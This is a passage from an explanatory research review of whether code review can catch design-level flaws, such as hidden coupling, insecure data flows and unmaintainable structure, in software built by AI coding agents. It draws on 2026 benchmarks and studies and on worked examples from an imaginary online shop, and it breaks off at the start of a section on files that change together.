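# Can reviewers catch design-level flaws in AI-built software, or only line-level bugs?

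## Design flaws, line-level bugs and code review

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it enters the shared codebase. Teams use review to find mistakes, keep code readable and spread knowledge of the system. On most projects, the author submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that a reviewer reads, comments on and then accepts or sends back. It remains unclear whether review catches faults in a system's design (how its parts divide up the work, what depends on what, where data travels) or mostly catches errors confined to a few lines.

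Whether reviewers can catch design flaws was a question before AI, but it mattered less when the person writing the code had also chosen its structure, often after discussing it with colleagues. Coding agents, AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps to complete a task, now do both. More than 40% of the pull requests on the code-hosting platform GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That makes 110 million pull requests in a month, about six times the March number. When an agent is asked for an invoice export, it returns a working feature and has already decided which module owns the export, which library does the work and which other parts of the system rely on it. Konrad and colleagues named this "vibe architecting". *Conserved amount, negotiable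 placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) summarizes their work as saying that agents make architectural decisions that nobody reviews as such.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of the 322 who answered questions on how their reviewing had changed since AI-assisted authoring, 71% agreed that it had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss design with them less in advance. One interviewee described a team that does design and coding in a single pull request. These reports describe what reviewers focus on but don't show whether they catch design flaws.

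*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for dropping human review because coding agents can already meet every stated goal of review, and faster, yet it reserves architecture decisions with long-lived consequences for human oversight. If people are to keep that job, it matters a lot whether review lets them do it. This is a case of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot fully check.

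### Line-level bugs and design-level flaws

A line-level bug is an error that a reader can recognise and fix within a few lines of code, such as a loop that stops one item early or a reversed comparison. A design-level flaw is a fault in how parts of a system are divided, connected or trusted, and it can't be seen in any single line. Design-level flaws come in three main kinds, each illustrated here with an example from an imaginary online shop.

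Hidden coupling is a dependency between parts of a system that their interfaces don't show, so that changing one part breaks another. Say the shop's order module writes delivery dates into a text field as "03/04/2026", and the billing module, written months later, reads the fourth and fifth characters to get the month. Neither module calls the other. A developer changes the date format to tidy it up, every test of the order module passes, and the next invoices go out wrong.

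An insecure data flow moves data from one level of trust to another without the check it needs. For example, an online shop stores whatever customers type as their display names, and an internal tool later inserts those names into a web page for support staff. Neither developer added a check, because one assumed a name was harmless text and the other assumed anything in the company's own database was safe. A customer who enters a small script as a display name can therefore run it in a staff member's browser.

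Code has an unmaintainable structure when the way it is organised makes later changes disproportionately difficult or risky. For example, the shop's software calculates sales tax at checkout, in refunds, in invoices, in the monthly report and in a dozen other places, each with its own copy of the rule. The copies all agree today, so nothing is broken. But when the tax law changes, a developer has to find and update every copy, and any they miss becomes a bug.

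The boundary between line-level bugs and design flaws is a matter of degree. If one page of the shop lacks a permission check, that is a line-level bug, and adding the line fixes it. If the system has no central place to check permissions, so whoever writes each page has to remember to do it, that is a design flaw, and adding the check to one page doesn't fix it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, makes the same distinction in *Insecure Design*. It says that a secure design can still have implementation defects, but that even a perfect implementation cannot fix an insecure design, because the needed control was never created.

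Some cases fall between design flaws and line-level bugs. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), which tests whether coding agents repair rule violations, includes breaches of project conventions, such as console output in service code or raw threads in the storage layer. A single line is enough to show such a breach, but the same line would be good code elsewhere, so a reader can recognize the problem only by knowing the rule and which part of the system the line is in. Such a rule is a design constraint because it governs how a change must be built, beyond what the change must do.

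### From Fagan's inspections to the pull request

Formal review goes back to IBM in the 1970s. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) set out a five-step procedure for a team of about four: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, plus the designer, the coder and the tester. The team got an overview of the work, and each member then studied the documents alone. At the inspection meeting a reader, usually the coder, paraphrased the material piece by piece, taking every branch of the logic at least once, while the others looked for errors. The author then reworked the material, and the moderator checked that every issue was resolved. The process was slow, at about 130 lines an hour for design and 150 for code in Fagan's figures for systems programming. Sessions were limited to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that.

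In Fagan's process, teams inspected the design before anyone wrote the code. Modern review has partly lost this step, but Fagan's design inspection dealt with fairly small details. One statement of the design would become three to ten instructions of code, and the checklist included such items as whether all constants were defined. Fagan defined an error as a condition that causes a malfunction or keeps the program from producing its specified results. He also told teams not to redesign anything or compare alternative solutions during the meeting. Although the report form had a code for maintainability, the procedure was not meant to catch a design that met its specification but would be very hard to change five years later.

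*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces how review then became more lightweight. In the 1990s, Votta showed that inspectors found most defects while preparing alone, which weakened the case for holding inspection meetings. Open-source projects such as Linux and Apache, whose contributors were spread around the world, reviewed patches by mailing list. Google built an internal web tool for review in 2006, and GitHub, which launched in 2008, popularized the pull request.

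A reviewer of a pull request today receives a title, a description, usually the results of automatic tests, sometimes a link to the task behind the change, and the diff, which shows the added and removed lines. The description may be empty, as it was for 34% of the 333,001 GitHub pull requests in an analysis cited by Kamalı and colleagues. The reviewer reads the diff, looks at the tests, perhaps opens some other files, and attaches comments to particular lines. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three options for the review: comment without a verdict, approve, or request changes. Reviewers can also reject the pull request entirely. There is no separate verdict on the design, so approving a change also approves its structure.

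*What to look for in a code review*, Google's guide for its own reviewers, calls the overall design the most important thing to cover, including whether the pieces interact sensibly and whether the change belongs in the codebase.

AI reviewers such as CodeRabbit and Gemini Code Assist increasingly review code too, posting comments on a change in the same place a person would. In most uses, a person still decides whether to accept the change, though Newman and colleagues quote one company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code.

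### Detection rate and precision

Two fractions describe how well any reviewer does, human or AI:

- detection rate = flaws reported ÷ flaws present
- precision = valid reports ÷ all reports

Researchers often call the share of errors that a review catches its recall. Fagan called it error detection efficiency and used it to estimate how many errors remain. If an inspection catches 50% of errors and has found 10 in a module, about 10 remain.

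A count of review comments, however careful, cannot give the detection rate without the total number of flaws in the code. Suppose the reviewers on a project leave 12 comments about design, all of them valid and each about a different flaw. Precision is 100%, but the detection rate depends on how many design flaws the code contained. If it contained 15, the reviewers caught 80% of them. If it contained 100, they caught 12% and missed 88. The 12 comments would look the same in both cases. The well-known finding, which Kamalı and colleagues cite, that about 75% of the changes that review prompts concern maintainability and 25% concern function also covers only what reviewers raised and leaves out the flaws they missed.

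An AI reviewer's comments can be mostly useful even when it misses most defects. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested AI reviewers on pull requests that each contained a known defect. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78.0% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team judging it by its comments alone would have thought it worked fairly well. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) also measures precision. Its annotators checked 150 comments from 11 AI tools and found that 91 of them, or 60.7%, identified real issues. The annotators did not review the pull requests themselves, so their work provides no detection rate for human reviewers to compare with this figure.

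Precision is hard to measure for design comments because someone has to decide which ones are valid. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) scores AI review comments against findings drawn from a reference solution. It does not report precision, because a reference solution can embody just one of several valid designs, and a comment that matches none of the findings may still be right. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares AI comments with those that people made on the same pull requests, and adds a third label, "plausible", for comments that are factually correct but that no person had made. This is fairer to the AI reviewer, but recall is still measured only against the issues that human reviewers happened to write down.

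### Estimating how many flaws were there

Nobody knows how many errors a program contains, so a detection rate is a share of the errors found, which are fewer than the errors present. This is easy to forget when reading the classic figure. Fagan reports that inspections of an insurance company's program had a detection efficiency of 82%, meaning they caught 38 of every 46 errors found during the inspections, testing and six months of use. Six months of use is a reasonably good way to find crashes and wrong totals, but the shop's sixteen copies of the tax rule would not have been counted unless the tax had changed in that time.

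Planting flaws on purpose lets researchers know exactly how many there are to find. *Fixed or Deleted?* uses 30 pull requests on copies of ten open-source projects, with planted defects in 25 and none in the other five. Before opening each pull request, the author specified a check for the planted defect and confirmed that it finds the defect in the changed code and not in the original. This method is limited for studying design, because a flaw planted this way has to fit inside a small feature and be clear-cut enough for a script to detect. Where a pull request had several defects, the author put them in separate files so that no single edit could fix two by accident. That helps with scoring, but a design flaw is nearly the opposite, since it is one fault spread over many files. Planted sets also reflect the experimenter's guess about which flaws are common.

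Tracing flaws back from later fixes avoids the guessing, because the flaws are real. The usual method, SZZ, takes the lines that a bug fix deleted or altered and uses the version history to find the earlier change that last touched them. That change is the suspected source of the bug, and if a reviewer approved it, the review missed the bug. Kamalı and colleagues report that research on approved changes at Mozilla found that 54% of reviews had missed bugs.

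*AgenticSZZ* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested tracing on 2,102 fixes for which developers had recorded the bug's origin. Direct tracing found 57.2% of the changes that had introduced the bugs. Another 28.0% were elsewhere in the history and required a wider search. In 14.1% of cases, the fix only added lines, so there was nothing to trace. The missing permission system is the same kind of case, because the flaw is an absence of code.

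Benchmarks that trace fixes back to the pull requests that introduced the bugs cover an even narrower range of flaws. Pereira and colleagues began with 2,294 fixes from SWE-Bench, a collection of real issues in Python projects, and kept 584. An AI filter retained fixes of incorrect behaviour and discarded refactoring, the restructuring of code without changing what it does. Each remaining fix then had to trace back to exactly one pull request. Either step can exclude design flaws, because people repair bad structure by refactoring, and bad structure tends to build up over many pull requests. Of the 174 cases used for testing, 82.8% are labelled "structural bugs", a term that in this taxonomy covers control flow and logic, such as a missing path or a wrong Boolean expression. Many of these are line-level bugs in the sense used here. Any method that begins with a fix will also miss the flaws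 that people tolerate and never fix.

Structural analysis tools can find design problems without relying on a fix or a complaint. They read the whole codebase and report architectural smells, which are patterns that suggest poor design, such as a circular dependency (A needs B, which needs A). It is doubtful that their output can serve as a list of the flaws present. *PyExamine A Comprehensive, UnOpinionated Smell Detection Tool for Python* (2025) reports a recall of 0.806 for architectural smells, lower than for other types. Expert evaluators also agreed with 25 of the tool's 31 architectural detections, or 80.65%, which matches the reported recall. So the "recall" looks like the share of the tool's detections that the evaluators accepted. If so, it is closer to precision and does not account for smells the tool missed.

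*On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools* (Lefever, Cai and colleagues, 2021) also found that several tools gave very different results on the same ten projects. Apart from size and complexity, measures taken from the code itself did not correlate even moderately with how often a file changed or had errors. Measures of co-change, meaning which files people tend to change together, correlated more strongly. This is encouraging for detecting hidden coupling, because if the billing file needs an edit every time the order file gets one, the two are connected, whatever their interfaces show. But measuring co-change requires a history of edits, and a system that an agent wrote last week has hardly any.

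The last option is to have experts review the same changes again, with more time, and treat everything they find as the total. This is probably the best of the four for design, because an expert can ask what the system is for and who will have to change it. But experts disagree. When three of them sorted 60 AI review comments for Pereira and colleagues into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions and noise, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. They were judging existing comments, which is presumably easier than finding flaws from scratch.

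There is a way to get some use out of the disagreement. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates the total from the overlap between inspectors. As *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains, many defects with only one finder point to a high total, and many shared finds point to a low one. In the simplest version, with two inspectors,

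estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

If inspector A finds 12 flaws, inspector B finds 10, and 6 of them are the same, the estimated total is 20. They have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. If only 2 are the same, the estimated total rises to 60. They have then found 20, so about 40 remain. In practice the method needs at least four inspectors to give usable results.

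The simple formula also assumes that the inspectors work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Design flaws violate the second assumption. If four experts review the same diff, none of them can see a coupling that does not show in it. They will find many of the same line-level bugs, so the formula will return a total that is too low. To count design flaws this way, the experts would need the whole system and some account of its intended design, and examining these would take much more work than the review being measured.

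## How coding agents make design decisions and what they build

A request to a coding agent leaves most design decisions open, and the agent has to make them to produce working code. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed six coding tools and identified five mechanisms by which agents make architectural choices implicitly.

The choice of model affects a program's design, because different models structure code differently. A developer who switches models changes the likely architecture, perhaps without realizing it. The way the agent divides up a task also affects the design. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives subtasks to sub-agents that work on separate files, and the divisions between subtasks tend to become the boundaries between modules. If one sub-agent writes the order code for a shop's software and another writes the billing code, the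 software gets an order module and a billing module, whether or not that is a good place to divide it.

Defaults fill in whatever the developer hasn't specified. Teams can write project rules in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session, but without such rules the agent falls back on patterns from its training data. Scaffolding, the automatic creation of a project's skeleton, leaves even more to defaults because the template's author has already chosen the framework, database, login system and hosting. The app builders Bolt.new, Lovable and v0 all default to the web technologies React, TypeScript and Tailwind.

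The fifth mechanism is the integration protocol, which is how the software connects to outside services. Some tools produce connections that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Older tools write each connection directly into the code, which ties the system to the platform that generated it. In both cases the tool makes the choice, and the team may never notice it.

Human developers also rely on defaults and templates, but according to Konrad and colleagues, agents make many of these decisions in one interaction, within seconds, and leave no record of the reasons. A reviewer who finds a database in an agent's code has to work out whether anyone wanted it, whereas they could ask a human colleague why they had added it.

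In a demonstration, Claude Code built a customer-service chatbot three times, each from a different prompt. A prompt to answer product questions from a list of FAQs produced 141 lines of code in 2 files. A prompt that asked for replies in a fixed data format, with validation, produced 472 lines in 4 files, including a retry handler and a fallback. A prompt that gave the chatbot three tools (a search, an account lookup and a way to hand over to a person) produced 827 lines in 6 files, with a SQLite database to store the chatbot's state.

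Konrad and colleagues present this as one task under three wordings, but the prompts ask for different functions, which accounts for much of the extra code. They partly acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with less prescriptive prompts. The parts that don't appear in the paper's summaries of the prompts, such as the database and the retry handler, are more interesting. Each version also comes from a single run, so some of the differences could be due to chance. A tool survey and a single-run case study are enough to show that agents make design decisions, but not how often those decisions are bad.

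### Design constraints that tests miss

One way to judge an agent's decisions is to compare them with what a project's developers have asked for. Django, a web framework, had a bug that caused duplicate results from a database. A developer fixed it by calling a function named distinct(), and the fix passed every test and was accepted. Developers then noticed that distinct() didn't handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports. They reverted the fix, and the bug stayed open for nearly ten years. When someone proposed a new fix, reviewers compared three options and chose a different function, Exists().

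In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same bug to an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The agent used distinct() and passed every test in the benchmark, which counted the bug as solved.

Their own benchmark, SWE-Shield, measures how often agents break a project's design constraints. A language model read past review discussions six comments at a time and extracted individual design suggestions, along with the reviewers' reasons. It then checked whether the code had changed to match each suggestion. The system merged similar suggestions into 10,885 constraints, each with a problem, one or more acceptable solutions and the conditions under which each solution applies. These constraints were then matched to issues (bug reports and feature requests) from two existing benchmarks. Human annotators checked all 2,458 matches and kept 1,787, covering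 495 issues in six projects.

Three language models grade each patch (an agent's proposed change) by voting on whether it satisfies or violates each constraint, or whether the constraint doesn't apply. The paper came out in April 2026 and tests GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, all from 2025.

On the easier of the two sets of issues, agents passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time, but only 33% to 43% of their patches satisfied every applicable constraint. On the harder set, they passed the tests 13% to 43% of the time, and 39% to 50% of their patches satisfied every applicable constraint. The remaining patches include some to which no constraint applied. For the agent with Gemini 3 Pro, 43% of patches satisfied every applicable constraint, 36% violated at least one, and 21% had none that applied. The published results imply that at least 21% of all this agent's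 patches passed the tests and violated a constraint.

It would be convenient if patches that pass tests also tended to respect the design. Yu and colleagues checked this with Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (one outcome fully determines the other). For two outcomes with two values each,

V = √(χ² ÷ n)

where n is the number of patches and χ² measures how far the observed counts depart from those that two unrelated outcomes would give. V was at most 0.12 for all seven combinations of agent and model, and none of the associations was statistically significant. So a passing test tells a reviewer almost nothing about whether the patch follows the project's design rules.

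This calculation may have a problem. The paper's stated method excludes patches to which no constraint applied, but its V figures and p-values are consistent with each other only if n includes those patches, presumably grouped with the violations. Including them would add noise to the result, so the real association could be somewhat stronger.

Telling the agents about the constraints helped a little. Yu and colleagues gave each agent the constraints for its issue and asked it to revise its patch. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37% to 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 40% to 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but every model except GPT-5 passed fewer tests than before. An experiment by Dente, Satriani and Papotti, cited in Ghimire and Damian's *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), suggests the same trade-off. When tasks added structural requirements, such as particular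 layers or ways of accessing data, the share of tests that agents passed dropped by 27 percentage points on average.

The violation rates in SWE-Shield come from a three-model vote, which matched human experts 80.8% of the time on a sample of 318 patches. An error rate of about one in five is large relative to the violation rates, which are between 36% and 46%. Yu and colleagues also found that some patches by the projects' own developers didn't fully follow the constraints, so full compliance isn't a realistic standard for people either.

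Many of the constraints are also fairly local. In another Django case, the lock() function was supposed to catch only one specific type of error, but the agent's patch caught a much broader class. A reviewer who knew the rule could see the violation in a single line. On the easier set, the average patch changes only 13 lines, which leaves little room to divide a system badly. SWE-Shield is good evidence that agents miss a project's unwritten rules, but weaker evidence about how they structure whole systems.

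### What happens when agents build on their own code

In the benchmarks behind SWE-Shield, an agent makes one change to a codebase that people designed, and never builds on its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when it does. The benchmark has 36 problems, each split into three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but no memory of the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure.

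In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, later ones add searches by code structure and automatic fixes, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. If the agent scatters Python-specific logic through the program at the start, instead of giving each language its own replaceable part, it will have to rewrite much of the program twice.

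Orlanski and colleagues track two measures of quality. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a function and grows with every "if" and loop:

- mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
- erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

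Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 20, and five functions of 25 lines with complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 100 together. Erosion is 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67. Verbosity, the other measure, is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate code elsewhere in the program.

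The paper's May 2026 version covers 15 models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. No agent solved any problem from start to finish. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints, a strict standard because each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones. Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%.

For example, the main function in one of Opus 4.7's programs grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, in which each of seven options had two nearly identical branches. It never moved the repeated logic into a shared function. Each addition is easy to follow in a diff, and a reviewer could reasonably approve any one of them.

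For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues computed the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the human projects, and average verbosity was 0.44 compared with 0.19. Erosion in the human projects varied little with popularity. Hobby projects averaged 0.33, and projects with at least 10,000 GitHub stars averaged 0.37.

The agents' code also got worse faster than human code. Erosion grew by 0.026 per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.005 between sampled points in a human project's history. These steps aren't equivalent, because each checkpoint adds a feature to a program that is still small, while a human project may be years old and change little between two samples. It is probably fairer to compare how often erosion rose at all, which was in 77% of agent runs and 53% of human projects.

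Instructions made a large difference to the level of quality. Orlanski and colleagues tried an "anti-slop" prompt that lists wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid:

| Code | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex, basic prompt | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, anti-slop prompt | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT 5.4, basic prompt | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
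| GPT 5.4, anti-slop prompt | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT 5.5, basic prompt | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.5, anti-slop prompt | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Human projects | not tested | 0.34 | 0.19 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had lower erosion than the average human project, but GPT 5.5 also passed far fewer checkpoints. The gap between agents and people therefore partly reflects what the agents were told to do, since the basic prompt asks only for a program that meets the specification. A prompt that made agents write a plan first also reduced erosion, but by less. With either prompt, the code usually still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same rate as with the basic prompt. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the run with the anti-slop prompt.

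It's less clear how much erosion matters. If it made code harder to extend, agents should do worse after a checkpoint with high erosion. But erosion's correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate was −0.018, practically zero, and its correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167. The number of lines of code predicted both better, at −0.212 and 0.502. An agent could also easily lower its erosion score by splitting a large function into arbitrary pieces, without making the program easier to understand. High erosion may still cause trouble for human maintainers, whom the benchmark doesn't test.

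### Do more capable models write worse structure?

In *AI-Generated Smells* (May 2026), Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby concluded that models write more bloated and more tightly coupled code as they become more capable. This would make review harder, since better models would produce both more code and worse designs. In one of the paper's two experiments, five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and two sizes of Qwen3-Coder, solved 90 programming-contest problems. In the other, MetaGPT, a system in which several agents take roles such as architect and engineer, wrote whole multi-file programs. The researchers then used the detection tool PyExamine to look for smells in the resulting code.

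On the contest problems, the more capable models tended to pack complex logic into single long functions. In the larger programs, Zhu and colleagues describe a "modular mirage", in which agents spread code over separate files without giving each file a coherent purpose. To a reviewer looking at the list of files, the code would seem better organized than it is. More detailed prompts did not help, and programs that ran correctly were as likely to have structural flaws as programs that failed.

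The amount of code also almost perfectly predicted how far the structure had decayed, which makes the main conclusion harder to interpret. Code from more capable models might have more smells partly because those models write longer programs, which have more places for a smell to occur.

Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion fell across four successive OpenAI models, from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.64, 0.51 and finally 0.49 for GPT 5.5, which also passed the most checkpoints. Across three versions of Anthropic's Opus, it rose from 0.70 to 0.75 and 0.76. These opposite trends don't fit a simple link between capability and bad structure. They look more like the result of differences in how companies train their models. However, erosion measures only complexity inside functions, so these results don't show whether newer models write more coupled code.

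Close human guidance doesn't remove these problems either. Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, used the AI code editor Cursor to build ten applications, which averaged 16,965 lines of code and 114 files. One researcher, who wrote no code, had Cursor write out the requirements and a list of features, then build and test one feature at a time. The applications met 91% of their requirements on average.

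Two analysis tools then checked the applications for design issues. CodeScene reported 1,305, and SonarQube reported 3,193 after the researchers removed 1,612 false positives, a third of its original reports. The tools agreed on only 133 issues. The most common problems included duplicated code, overly complex code and very long methods. Most of the findings concern single methods or files, so they are better evidence of unmaintainable structure than of hidden coupling. Without similar applications by human developers for comparison, it is also unclear whether SonarQube's rate of about 19 issues per thousand lines is better or worse than a typical team's.

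### Agents in established projects

Most agents work on existing software. To test whether a project's structure gets worse after its developers adopt an agent, researchers use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in that project with the change in similar projects that didn't adopt one. They need this comparison because software tends to grow and decay anyway.

Suppose warnings from an analysis tool rise from 100 to 140 in projects that adopt an agent, and from 100 to 110 over the same months in matched projects that don't. About 10 of the 40 extra warnings would probably have appeared anyway, so the estimated effect of adoption is 30 warnings. This method assumes that the trends in both groups would have been parallel without the agent. Researchers can check whether they were parallel before adoption, but not whether they would have stayed parallel afterward.

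*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The paper also found that the accumulated problems slowed later development.

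Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, asked whether the same decline shows up in the architecture. Their study, from June 2026, covers 151 open-source Java projects, of which 74 showed signs of using agents such as Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor. They followed each project for 13 months, from six months before adoption to six months after. A tool called Arcan looked for four architectural smells:

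- A cyclic (circular) dependency makes it hard to change or reuse one part without the rest.
- An unstable dependency is a package that relies on a less stable one. A package counts as unstable if it depends on many others and few depend on it.
- A hub-like dependency is a part that many others depend on and that itself depends on many others.
- A god component is an oversized package with too many responsibilities.

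After projects adopted agents, the number of smells per thousand lines of code fell by 6.7% relative to the comparison projects. Larsen and Moghaddam show that this happened because the code grew, not because agents improved the architecture. The number of smells barely changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82), while the amount of code grew by 12.8% (p = 0.003). For example, a project with 300 smells in 100,000 lines has 3.0 per thousand. If it gains 12,800 lines and 3 smells, it has 2.7 per thousand, even though no smells were removed.

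The unchanged count is still fairly good news, since 12.8% more code could have brought 12.8% more smells. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so smells could have grown almost as fast as the code. The total also mostly reflects cycles, which averaged 333 per project, while each of the other types averaged fewer than 10. Unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, but the rise was not significant after correcting for testing several smells at once.

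Some limits of the study probably favour the agents. The projects were mature, so people had already settled their main structure. The study omits some of the largest projects because Arcan ran out of memory on them. Six months may also be too short for a slow decline to show.

More fundamentally, Arcan detects only which parts of the code refer to which others, so it would miss every example from the imaginary shop. The billing module reads a date out of a text field without ever referring to the order module, so Arcan would find no dependency between them. The unchecked display name passes through the database without creating a dependency loop or hub. Sixteen copies of the tax rule might even look good in its results, because code that copies a rule doesn't have to depend on anything. Larsen and Moghaddam note that their measures don't capture what the designers intended or whether the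 code follows it. The study is decent evidence that agents don't quickly tangle the dependencies of an established project, but it can't rule out the other kinds of design flaw.

This may be why the results of He and colleagues look so much worse. Their measures mostly concern the code inside modules, and agents might write complicated code there while respecting the boundaries between modules. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest this explanation but did not test it. The amount of code also matters. They put the growth in code among Cursor adopters at 28.6%, so a 30% rise in warnings means warnings per line hardly changed. The rise in complexity is harder to explain away, since it remained when He and colleagues accounted for the pace of development.

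A more direct approach is to check whether agents break rules that a project has written down. In a November 2026 study, Ghimire and Damian took 184 written rules about which parts of a system may depend on which others, turned them into automatic checks, and used these to compare 7,480 commits (saved sets of changes). Of the commits with traces of an agent, 0.29% broke a rule, compared with 0.16% of other commits. There were only 14 breaches in total, so the difference could easily be chance. Such breaches seem to be rare with or without an agent, at least where a team has written the rule down.

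### Can other developers extend the code?

All these measures are proxies for how hard the code will be to change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

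The developers in the second phase took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the original author had used AI. Any benefit or harm was too small for the experiment to detect reliably. In the first phase, the assistants reduced the time taken by a median of 30.7%.

This is the best evidence here that AI-assisted code need not be harder to maintain, because it measures maintenance work directly. But Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when most assistants completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat. The participants still decided how to build the feature, and they added it to an application whose structure already existed. The experiment also involved only one round of further changes, whereas the agents' code in SlopCodeBench got worse over several. A similar experiment would be much more informative if new developers extended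 a system that one of today's agents had designed and already changed many times.

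## What a code diff shows and what it hides

A diff shows the changed lines, which usually contain the evidence of a line-level bug. It leaves out unchanged files, where some of the evidence of a design-level flaw often lies. So a reviewer who reads every line of the diff with equal care may catch a bug but miss a design flaw.

A diff shows the changed lines in each file, with a few unchanged lines around each change. Reviewers can usually open other files too, but they need a reason to and some idea of where to look. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli point out in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* that review tools sort changes alphabetically by file path, which leaves reviewers to work out how the changes connect.

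### Four pull requests to an online shop

Suppose the imaginary shop's software has separate modules for billing, orders and notifications, and at first none of them uses another. Over a few weeks, three pull requests each add one import, a line that lets a file use code from another module:

1. Invoices should list the items in an order, so billing/invoice.py imports the orders module.
2. Customers should get an email when a parcel ships, so orders/shipping.py imports the notifications module.
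3. Emails should state how much the customer still owes, so notifications/email.py imports the billing module.

The third import creates a circular dependency, or cycle, in which billing depends on orders, orders depends on notifications, and notifications depends on billing. The diff for the third pull request shows one sensible import in one file. A reviewer who opens billing/invoice.py learns that billing uses orders, but must also look in orders/shipping.py to find the cycle. A cycle of n modules requires at least n imports, and if they are added one at a time, the last diff shows only one of them.

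The new line in the third pull request causes a problem only because the other two came first. If the third had come first, it would have been harmless, and one of the others would have closed the cycle. If all three are open at the same time, no reviewer sees a change that closes a cycle, because each compares their change with a codebase that doesn't contain the other two.

The fourth pull request adds gift cards. Until now, the database column amount_due has held the full price of each order. The file orders/checkout.py now subtracts the value of any gift card before it writes to that column. A nightly job in jobs/sales_tax.py adds up the same column to work out how much sales tax the shop owes, which depends on the full price however the customer pays. Nobody edits the job, so its total is too low from the next night on.

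This pull request also contains a line-level bug. If a gift card is worth more than the order, the amount due becomes negative. A reviewer can see this in the line that does the subtraction and ask for a minimum of zero. They may then approve the corrected change without learning that the tax job exists.

| Pull request | Flaw | Files that hold the evidence | Files in the diff |
|---|---|---|---|
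| 1. Billing uses orders | None yet | billing/invoice.py | billing/invoice.py |
| 2. Orders uses notifications | None yet | orders/shipping.py | orders/shipping.py |
| 3. Notifications uses billing | Circular dependency | billing/invoice.py, orders/shipping.py, notifications/email.py | notifications/email.py |
| 4. Gift cards | Negative amount due | orders/checkout.py | orders/checkout.py |
| 4. Gift cards | Tax total too low | orders/checkout.py, jobs/sales_tax.py | orders/checkout.py |

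A program can easily find the cycle because the import lines contain all the evidence, and a team can use an automatic dependency rule to reject it. The tax problem is harder to find because the checkout code and the job never import each other. A text search for "amount_due" would probably find the job, but the reviewer would have to suspect that something else reads the column. The search would fail if the job loaded all the columns without naming them.

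### Hidden coupling and files that change together

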